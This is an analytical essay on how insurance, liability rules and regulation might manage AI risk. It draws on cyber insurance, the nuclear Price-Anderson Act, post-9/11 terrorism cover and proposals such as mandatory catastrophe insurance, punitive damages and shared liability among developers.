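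Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to the COVID-19 pandemic, which insurers had not foreseen, and notes that loss ratios later returned to normal. The pandemic probably helped criminals, because employees connected to company systems from home. But Munich Re dates the rise in ransomware claims to about 2019, so insurers were underestimating the risk before the pandemic.

### Required controls and continuous scanning

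After these losses, insurers began to refuse customers that lacked basic protections. The best known is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for an association of insurers, describes an airport that Allianz turned down partly because it lacked this protection for remote access. The report also cites a survey in which 76% of companies had spent more on security to apply for insurance. However, a seller of security products ran that survey, and companies may not properly use the products they buy.

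A requirement can also reach small customers, whose premiums are too small to allow much of a discount. The average American company with a dedicated cyber policy pays only $2,287 a year for it, Risk & Insurance reports. Discounts are also slow, because insurers can normally offer them only when they sell or renew a policy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025).

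Many insurers scan their customers' systems from the internet throughout the year. In March 2024, for example, insurers warned customers about a flaw in Citrix software and told them how to fix it. A scan costs little per customer, so an insurer can afford it even for a small pharmacy. But a scan cannot show whether the pharmacy's backups work or whether staff follow security rules. In one survey that Pain and Romanosky cite, almost a third of respondents did not know whether their policy included any free security services.

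Trout and colleagues think insurers acted too late, and that ransomware losses would have been smaller if reinsurers had pressed for multi-factor authentication earlier. As with directors' and officers' insurance, an insurer that demands precautions when its competitors don't can lose customers, especially when prices are falling. In the first quarter of 2026, American cyber insurers cut prices for the eighth quarter in a row, so their power to insist on precautions has probably weakened again.

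### Schwarcz and Wolff's argument

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurers helped companies pay for incidents and avoid liability for them, but did little to improve security. They expect AI insurers to do the same.

Liability for poor security was weak to begin with. Victims of data theft often cannot show that they lost money, and software companies' contracts usually limit what a hacked customer can recover. A company could therefore reduce its legal costs by managing lawsuits well, without making its systems harder to attack.

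Insurers also had trouble finding out which precautions worked. A questionnaire can establish that a company uses multi-factor authentication, but not that it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) attributes the reliance on questionnaires partly to competition. Brokers and customers dislike intrusive inspections, so an insurer that insists on them loses business. Most insurers set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry, which gives the company little reason to spend more on security.

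Lawyers often keep insurers from using claims to fill the gap in the data. In the United States, the insurer's emergency hotline often connects a hacked company to a law firm, which oversees the technical investigation. Investigators may avoid writing a formal report, because people suing the company could obtain it. The insurer then pays the claim without learning which precautions were in place.

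The same could easily happen after the tacrolimus overdose. If the vendor's lawyers asked an engineer to explain the error by telephone and write nothing down, the insurer might never learn whether the vendor had turned off its dose check, and so could not tell its other customers whether such checks work. An insurer could require a written report before paying, as Trout and colleagues propose, but the vendor would want assurance that the patient's lawyers could not use it.

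Schwarcz and Wolff think AI will be harder to assess than ordinary computer systems, partly because experts do not agree on how to make it safe. An IBM study they cite suggests that insurers could still begin with simple requirements, such as access controls, that do not depend on resolving this disagreement. In the study, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems.

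Trout also replies that insurers can require precautions even when they cannot price them. Premiums based on revenue can still discourage risky growth, because a vendor that doubles its sales pays more. Such premiums could correct the excessive activity that negligence law permits, but a careful vendor would pay as much for growing as a careless one.

Insurers may also be able to do more for AI safety than they have for cybersecurity. A company that loses its files to ransomware bears much of the cost itself, so it already has a reason to prevent the attack. Trout expects insurance to do more when a company's victims are strangers, as the tacrolimus patient is to the AI vendor. But this depends on patients being able to win their claims, and victims' difficulty in doing so was one of the weaknesses in cyber.

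Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require audits, tests and reports of AI incidents. Congress did not pass a law requiring companies in critical industries to report cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay partly on the hope that insurers would collect the data. Insurers could use such reports, so mandatory reporting would also improve the insurance market that Schwarcz and Wolff distrust.

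### Which precautions predict claims

In a study summarized in Pain and Romanosky's report, Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen tested whether insurers use the information they have. The data were a large broker's records of American companies from 2019 to 2022. Companies with past incidents or poor security scores from outside scans were more likely to buy insurance. Among companies that applied, answers on the questionnaire helped predict who got cover, but the scan score did not, and it had no meaningful effect on the premium. Insurers limited their losses mainly by capping how much cover they sold, especially to large companies.

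This supports Schwarcz and Wolff's account of pricing. But Ning also found no sign that companies became less secure after buying insurance, so moral hazard may be small in this market. Insurers may also have had good reasons to ignore the scores, since often only the largest insurers had access to them and the scoring companies sometimes revised them after an incident.

Outside scores seem to contain useful information. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and Bitsight, which sells such scores, compared security data with claims for 62,000 organizations in 67 countries, according to Global Reinsurance. Carrier Management reports that an insurer could have cut its loss ratio by about 16% by dropping the riskiest fifth of its customers. If those customers paid a fifth of the premiums, they accounted for about a third of the claims, or twice as much per dollar of premium as everyone else. Both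 companies profit if insurers rely more on this kind of data.

In a separate study, the broker Marsh found that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack had fewer breach claims. The rehearsals may have helped, but companies that rehearse are probably more careful in other ways too. To find out whether a particular precaution prevents claims, an insurer would have to introduce it at some customers before others and compare the two groups.

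Loss ratios differ between insurers by much more than the effect Gallagher Re found. Insurance Business' *The era of cyber insurance repricing has closed* reports that the 2024 loss ratios of 15 insurers ranged from the low teens to the mid-70s, and attributes the gap to underwriting quality. Dropping the riskiest fifth of customers would reduce a loss ratio of 75% only to about 63%. The rest of the gap could come from better advice to customers, but also from higher prices, different industries or the luck of avoiding one very large claim. Choosing customers well is profitable for the insurer, but it prevents attacks only if the rejected companies then improve their security.

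### Insured companies in Germany

Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) offers more direct evidence that insured companies are better protected. It reports that insured companies' losses in Germany rose by about 70% over four years, while the economic impact of cybercrime there rose by 250%. Allianz calls this a gap of more than three to one, but that ratio compares growth rates. Insured losses ended at about half of what they would have been if they had grown as fast as the wider total.

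Better security may explain part of this. Among Allianz's large and mid-sized customers, the number of claims in the first half of 2025 was about the same as a year earlier, but their severity fell by more than half. Allianz credits faster detection, since an attack that ends in stolen and locked data can cost 1,000 times as much as one a company stops early. It also says criminals have been turning to smaller companies with weaker defenses, which would mean some of the harm has only moved to them.

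Insurers' choice of customers is an equally plausible explanation. Link11, a security company, quotes a German broker who said in 2024 that insurers were rejecting half of the applicants with revenue above €10 million because of poor security. Insured companies also tend to be larger. ZEW's *Companies Insure Against Cyberattacks*, a survey of German information businesses, found that about two-thirds of those with at least 100 employees had cyber insurance, compared with 46% of small ones.

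Higher prices would reduce an insurer's loss ratio but not the losses themselves. However, insurers that raise prices often also raise deductibles and lower limits, so they pay less for the same attack. The wider total is also uncertain. Allianz does not name its source for it, but the best-known German estimate comes from a survey of about 1,000 companies by the industry association Bitkom. Insurance Journal reports that the survey put the cost at €267 billion in 2024, including other kinds of sabotage as well as cybercrime.

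British figures suggest the opposite, at least for 2024. Cyber insurers there had £197 million of claims that year, 230% more than in 2023, while the number of policies grew by only 17%, according to PYMNTS's *Insurer Beazley Responds to Unsustainable Rates in the Cyber Market*. The value of claims per policy therefore nearly tripled. A few large attacks could have caused most of that increase, but being insured did not keep losses down that year.

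### When AI finds the flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals with a similar model could attack many policyholders through the same flaw before anyone repaired it. Insurers were poorly placed to charge for this risk because they had made their steepest price cuts in the six months before the announcement, and an insurer that had just sold a one-year policy would normally have to wait until renewal to raise its price.

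It is not yet clear whether insurers have changed their terms in response. According to Risk & Insurance, the AI threats AM Best raised in July were faked calls from company executives and the theft of encrypted data to unlock later. Neither threat involves newly discovered flaws.

Insurers can respond before policies renew by scanning for each new flaw and telling customers to fix it, as they did with Citrix. Pain and Romanosky suggested a month before the announcement that insurers could also help pay for coordinated searches for flaws and for automated defenses. As with other safety research, each insurer has a reason to let the others pay. The large cyber insurers have a joint organization for sharing data, CyberAcuView, but they founded it only in 2021, after the ransomware losses had begun.

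## Catastrophic losses: evidence from nuclear power and terrorism, and proposals for AI

The NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion. An AI catastrophe could cost thousands of times as much. Many experts warn that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon. For comparison, Trout and colleagues note that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone.

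No company could pay damages for a catastrophic loss, so the threat of damages does little to make companies prevent one. Insurance doesn't cover the shortfall. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for each claim, and lawsuits over the same error share one limit. If the limit is $5 million and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays only $5 million in total.

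Past claims are even less helpful for predicting catastrophic losses than for predicting ordinary AI risks. By 1972, American insurers of nuclear property had made a substantial profit over thirteen years. But a single accident could have cost them more than twice the premiums they had earned in that time, according to McClure (1972), in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance*. The insurers opposed any cut in rates, and they were right not to treat thirteen profitable years as proof that the risk was small.

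If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, and a company that cared only about money would have no more to lose than it would from bankruptcy. Trout argues that insurance could still help indirectly, because precautions against survivable catastrophes may also make extinction less likely. This is plausible for some precautions, such as guarding a model against theft, but others might fail against a far more capable system.

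### What the developers could pay

Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial liability and property cover. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear plants, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several.

In 2025, Trout asked whether a sudden $20 billion bill for an accident would bankrupt the leading AI developers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could clearly have paid. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising money, unless the accident had scared investors away.

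Anthropic has become much richer since then. Investors valued the whole company at about $60 billion in early 2025, and by Mowshowitz's count it now has $131 billion on hand. A $20 billion bill would take about 15% of that $131 billion, much of which Anthropic has already committed to computing power.

The most insurance Anthropic could buy would therefore add fairly little to what it can already pay. Trout concludes that limited assets are not the main problem at the largest developers. He worries more about overconfidence and the race for market share, which an insurer might restrain by inspecting developers and setting conditions.

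### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the main precedent for insuring a new technology that could cause a catastrophe. In the 1950s, power companies were reluctant to build reactors because an accident could lead to enormous claims, and insurers had no record of accidents. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance and caps what the industry must pay the public after an accident.

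The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts, which would apply to a $10 billion accident as follows:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum | Share of a $10 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, equally | $15.8 billion | $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor |
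| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No set amount | Nothing |

The industry's liability for one accident is therefore capped at about $16.3 billion. To protect the owners' finances, the law also limits their payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year. Victims of the $10 billion accident would wait about four years for the last of the money, and victims of a larger accident could wait nearly seven.

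The insurance covers almost anyone who contributed to the accident, not only the plant's owner. If a faulty valve causes a meltdown, the plant's policy pays on behalf of the valve's manufacturer too. Lawyers call this channeling liability to the operator. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that insurers value channeling because without it every supplier would want its own policy, and insurers might have to pay for the same accident many times over. After a severe release of radiation, the operator also gives up most of its legal defenses, so victims need to prove only that the release injured them.

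A similar rule for AI would let the victims of a catastrophe claim on the developer's insurance without having to work out which mistakes were the developer's and which were the vendor's. But it would remove much of the vendor's reason to prevent accidents.

The government originally promised up to $500 million on top of the insurers' $60 million. In 1975, Congress began to replace that promise by making reactor owners share one another's losses, and by late 1982 there were enough large reactors for the government's share to disappear. Insurers offer $500 million today, which is less in real terms than their $60 million in 1957, worth $546 million in 2019 prices. Most of the added coverage has come from the power companies.

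### How insurers price a reactor

American Nuclear Insurers cannot calculate premiums from claims, so its underwriters rely on judgment. They consider a reactor's type, size, containment, operating record and nearby population. The pool also inspects plants and can add a surcharge for what it finds. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

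A 40% difference in that premium, about the largest that Trout and colleagues report for nuclear plants, would come to only $440,000 a year. By comparison, cleaning up the reactor that partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost about $973 million. An owner probably cares far more about losing the plant than about the liability premium.

Owners can also get part of their premiums back. The pool puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve and, ten years later, returns what is left after claims from across the industry. In 2018 it returned 92% of the reserve from 2008. An accident at one plant therefore reduces every owner's refund, which gives owners a small financial interest in each other's safety.

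Trout cites a 1981 study as evidence that insurers can price the risk of a nuclear accident without claims data. According to the study, premiums implied that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But insurers also charge for uncertainty and for the capital they put at risk. They may therefore have thought an accident much less likely than their premiums implied, in which case their apparent accuracy was partly luck.

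### Insurers, the regulator and the industry's inspectors

The NRC licenses and inspects reactors and can order one to shut down. After Three Mile Island, the industry also founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends experienced staff from other plants to assess each plant and grade its performance.

Trout reports that the insurers' safety ratings agree with the findings of both bodies. This suggests that the ratings measure something real, but it isn't evidence that the insurers discovered it themselves. Arceneaux and colleagues report that underwriters consider a plant's record with regulators, among other things, so some agreement with the NRC is inevitable.

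Insurers do have some influence, because a plant cannot legally operate without insurance. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required owners to carry insurance, now at least $1.06 billion, for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the power companies, sells it. Trout and colleagues consider the mutual critical to the industry's self-regulation. In both cases, though, insurers have influence because the government requires the insurance.

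*Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) describes the arrangement as a partnership between the federal government, insurers and power companies. Nobody can measure each partner's contribution as researchers did with Michigan's fuel tanks, because the United States has had only one major reactor accident and every reactor has been subject to all three. Insurers have probably reinforced the work of the NRC and the institute, but the NRC could have ordered most of the same precautions without the insurers.

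### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics say the Price-Anderson Act spares the nuclear industry the full cost of its risks. The economist Anthony Heyes, in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, writes that the act has largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside the plant. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) adds that no operator has a reason to consider the financial cost of hazards at its own site, because operators share the risk.

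Insurers charge more for a reactor near a city, so that claim is slightly too strong. But it describes the second layer well. That layer provides about 97% of the money, and operators owe the same amount for each reactor, regardless of how safe it is.

Supporters reply that the law guarantees victims compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets and one reactor causes $100 billion of harm. Without the law, victims could collect at most $10 billion plus any insurance, and the company would lose everything. Under the law, victims can collect $16.3 billion, of which the company pays only about $166 million. The law therefore improves compensation but greatly weakens the incentive that liability gives each operator to prevent accidents. Copying it for AI without an equivalent of the NRC would weaken that incentive without putting anything in its place.

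The United States has never needed the second layer. Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the industry's liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, so victims would depend on Congress for almost half of their compensation.

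### When insurers withdrew after 9/11

Before September 11, 2001, most American commercial insurance policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but insurers had changed little in response. The 9/11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and they quickly began to exclude terrorism or charge far more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

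Banks often lend only to borrowers with full insurance. Trout and colleagues report that the new exclusions halted major construction projects and grounded commercial aircraft. Several insurers left the nuclear pool because it covered terrorism at reactors. The pool kept that cover, but for a time all its customers shared a single limit.

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, under which the government reimburses insurers for part of their losses from a large attack. Insurers have since returned to the market. The nuclear pool restored separate limits for each policy and in 2003 raised them from $200 million to $300 million. Specialist firms began modeling terrorism risk, and underwriters consider the models very uncertain but better than nothing.

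The backstop rewards precaution much less. The government charges insurers no premium for it in advance, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Suppose a landlord's expected terrorism losses are $1 million a year, and security barriers costing $300,000 a year would halve them. An insurer that bears the whole risk saves $500,000 and can offer a discount that pays for the barriers. If the government reimburses 80% of losses free of charge, the insurer saves only $100,000, so it can't offer a large enough discount and the landlord doesn't buy the barriers. If the government charged for its share and took $400,000 off that charge when the building had barriers, they would be worth buying again.

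Trout and colleagues fear that insurers could abandon AI in the same way. They warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage might cost the economy several trillion dollars. The 9/11 attacks suggest a smaller multiple. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for deaths and property damage. At the same ratio, a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage would cost about $270 billion in total. The trillion-dollar estimate could still be right, because investment in AI now drives much of American economic growth, but only if an AI accident set off a general slowdown.

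### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout wants governments to require insurance only from the few developers with the most advanced models, and only for named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or chemical, biological and nuclear harm. Developers could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because it would share its owner's overconfidence and desire to win the AI race.

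Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover, at 6% to 10% of the limit each year. He expects that none would sell cover much above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, compared with about $4 million at the nuclear pool's rate of about 0.2%. Trout therefore proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, and threatening to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers don't. He cites the nuclear pool as a precedent for the threat, but Arceneaux and colleagues describe the pool as voluntary, which is why some insurers could leave it after 9/11.

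If five developers formed a mutual and shared losses equally, a $2 billion claim against one would cost each of them $400 million. They would therefore have a reason to inspect one another, and could lend the mutual their engineers who understand the models. The mutual could also pay for shared safety research.

Trout argues against a broad mandate that would require many developers and deployers to carry, for example, $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm. Under such a mandate, Trout expects insurers to compete on price, wait for claims, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them, while the largest companies would insure themselves through captives. The argument is more convincing for catastrophes than for smaller accidents, where compulsory insurance might still make small vendors more careful, as it did with drillers in Texas.

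The strongest objection to the narrow mandate is that insurers cannot price the risk, which Schwarcz and Wolff argue based on cyber insurance. Trout replies that a government agency would have the same difficulty, and that required safeguards and crude premiums would still help.

Experience with nuclear insurance supports part of this reply, since insurers have set premiums by judgment for more than sixty years. But reactors run for decades with few changes in design, and underwriters can compare dozens of sites. An AI mutual would have only a few members, whose models change every few months. Its premiums would be largely guesswork, so its value would depend on whether it enforced its safety conditions.

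The members might not want it to. A $400 million share of a claim is small for a company with $131 billion, and each member would be judging its closest competitors. They could agree on lenient rules that slowed none of them down, or on strict ones that kept new companies out. Trout would require the mutual to meet a high standard of financial strength, which would help ensure that it could pay claims but would not make its inspectors strict.

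Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry, but they provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market. Investors would need someone to assess the developers before buying the bonds.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk.

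Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident. It also has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe so large that nobody could collect damages, which a court values at $1 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected cost from ordinary liability is only $500,000 a year, all of it for the smaller accident. A safeguard that halved both risks for $40 million a year would benefit society, but it would save the developer $250,000 a year in liability.

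To make the developer take the catastrophe into account, the court would award $10 billion in punitive damages after a smaller accident, because a 1% chance of paying $10 billion is an expected cost of $100 million a year. The developer would then install the safeguard, because doing so would save it about $50 million a year.

The award depends almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. At 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages should be $100 billion, and at 1 in 100,000, they should be $1 billion. The size of the award is also a legal problem. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one is 200 times. Judges may consider harm that the defendant's conduct could have caused, but applying that principle to a trillion-dollar catastrophe that did not happen would stretch it severely.

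Weil's best answer is that ignoring the catastrophe amounts to estimating the risk at zero, which is probably further from the truth. A court could deliberately choose a low estimate and still improve the incentive. But the proposal would work only if developers could pay the award and had to report accidents, because the prospect of a $10 billion award would give them a reason to hide a near miss.

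Nuclear insurers oppose punitive damages, arguing that they give a few victims a windfall from money that others need. The Price-Anderson Act forbids such damages when the government has to pay. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that limiting punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, but report that scholars disagree about whether this would benefit society.

### Shared liability among developers

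Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed "shared residual liability" for frontier AI companies. If a catastrophe bankrupts the developer that caused it, the other developers pay what it still owes. For example, if a developer with $20 billion causes $120 billion of harm, four surviving rivals might owe $25 billion each. This resembles the second layer of nuclear insurance, except that the company at fault first pays everything it has.

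The threat of such a bill would give the richest developers a strong reason to worry about the most careless one. They could press for common standards, share safety research and report dangerous conduct. Trout and colleagues point out that developers already share a reputation, since an AI accident like Three Mile Island would hurt them all.

One objection to Friedman's scheme is that careful companies would pay for accidents caused by a competitor they cannot control. They have no right to inspect its models, and it would resist sharing its trade secrets. Nuclear operators accepted a similar burden, but for most of the industry's history, American power companies had regional monopolies and lost nothing by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers. The scheme would probably need an independent inspector with access to every developer, which the mutual could provide.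 Without one, shared liability would compensate victims better but might not prevent many accidents.

### Regulation before a catastrophe

Schwarcz and Wolff would begin with public rules, such as mandatory audits and incident reports, and Ramakrishnan also wants regulation before any harm occurs. Regulation is the most direct response to the risk of extinction because a regulator can forbid the release of a dangerous model even if its developer is bankrupt, uninsured or convinced that nothing will go wrong.

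Regulators, however, may not know what to require. Trout says nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies, and Trout and colleagues add that rules for a new technology tend to arrive too early or too late. Supporters of regulation can reply that an agency can demand information, whereas an insurer may not insist on it for fear of losing customers. Audits and incident reports are also useful before anyone agrees on what a safe model is.

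Insurance could hinder regulation if politicians treated it as a substitute, as Schwarcz and Wolff think they did in cybersecurity. Trout accepts this danger but argues that insurance and regulation can support each other. The threat of government action can keep private inspectors honest, and insurers have sometimes lobbied for mandatory safety devices, such as airbags.

Experience with nuclear power suggests that insurance and government regulation can coexist, as Trout argues, but the government regulated reactors from the start and kept the power to close them. A government that followed this example would give an AI regulator access to the insurer's inspection reports and the power to stop a release that the insurer was willing to cover. It could also share the results of its own classified tests with the insurer, as Trout and colleagues propose.
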